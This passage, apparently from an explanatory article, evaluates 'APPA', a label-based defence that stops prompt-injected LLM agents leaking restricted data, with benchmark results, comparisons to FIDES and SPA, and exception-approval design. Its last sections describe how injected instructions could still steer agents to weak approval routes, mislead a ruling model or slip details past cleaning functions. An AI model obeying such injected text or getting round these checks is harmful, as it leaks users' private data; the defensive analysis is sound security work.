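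Each cast has a ceiling, which is the least restrictive label it may assign. With a ceiling of "company staff", even a faulty cast can't make a record public. *APPA* proves that no sequence of casts can exceed these ceilings. The operator still has to trust the cast within its ceiling. If the ceiling is "public" and a classifier mistakes a private record for a public one, the record can leak.

### APPA's tests

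*APPA* reports 6,600 test runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The runs don't include AgentDojo, because its attacks no longer work on some current models. None of them succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna in 160 unprotected runs, so even a defence that did nothing would have had zero successful attacks.

Bench-Corp, the researchers' own benchmark, has 20 office tasks that often require the agent to do something else after reading restricted data. The ranges cover all three models, with and without a prompt that encouraged them to follow hidden instructions:

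| Setting on Bench-Corp | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| APPA's agent without the guard | 88–93% | 30–38% |
| APPA | 87–91% | 0% |
| Two configurations of FIDES | 36–46% | 26–35% |

The protection barely reduced the number of completed tasks here. With GPT-5.6 Luna, removing the separate branches lowered the completion rate from 88% to 56.5%, and removing the list of remedies lowered it to 35%. No attacks succeeded in either case. The drops in completion suggest that the branches and remedies account for much of the completed work.

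The comparison with FIDES is weaker evidence. The researchers designed Bench-Corp around APPA's features and wrote the FIDES policies themselves. Those policies left out some of the rules the tasks tested, such as sending a message only once or only to a particular recipient, so the failure to enforce those rules isn't evidence against FIDES's design.

APPA's effect on task completion looks worse on AgentThreatBench, a benchmark by other developers. With ordinary prompts, unprotected agents completed 83 to 92% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in 12 to 14% of runs. With APPA, no attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 64 to 76% of the tasks. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because in three tasks agents often gave a correct answer in APPA's fixed format but failed because it lacked an exact phrase.

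No attack succeeded in any of APPA's 1,320 protected runs. These runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than runs on 1,320 different designs would be.

### Who can authorise an exception in APPA

APPA's own check is deterministic, but a ruling that grants an exception can come from a person, a fixed rule or another language model. The operator limits what each may approve, and the agent's model can't create a new route to approval, widen those limits or alter a call after its approval. Labels become less restrictive only through cleaning functions and branch results that the operator has registered. A ruling lets one call through without changing any label.

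An injected instruction could still steer the agent towards the weakest route on the list. It might lead a model that issues rulings to accept a false explanation, or get a personal detail reworded so that the cleaning function misses it. It could also make a branch return a false value in the permitted format, such as a high severity rating for a trivial bug. SPA avoids some of these attacks by giving no reason when it rejects a plan, but its agents can't recover from a block.

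The operator can limit the damage by registering few routes and setting stricter checks on those that could do more harm. For example, a fixed rule can approve replies that draw only on customer-safe documents, while a person decides on refunds. The operator could then review the log of rulings to see which exceptions the agents use, and remove those that nobody needs.
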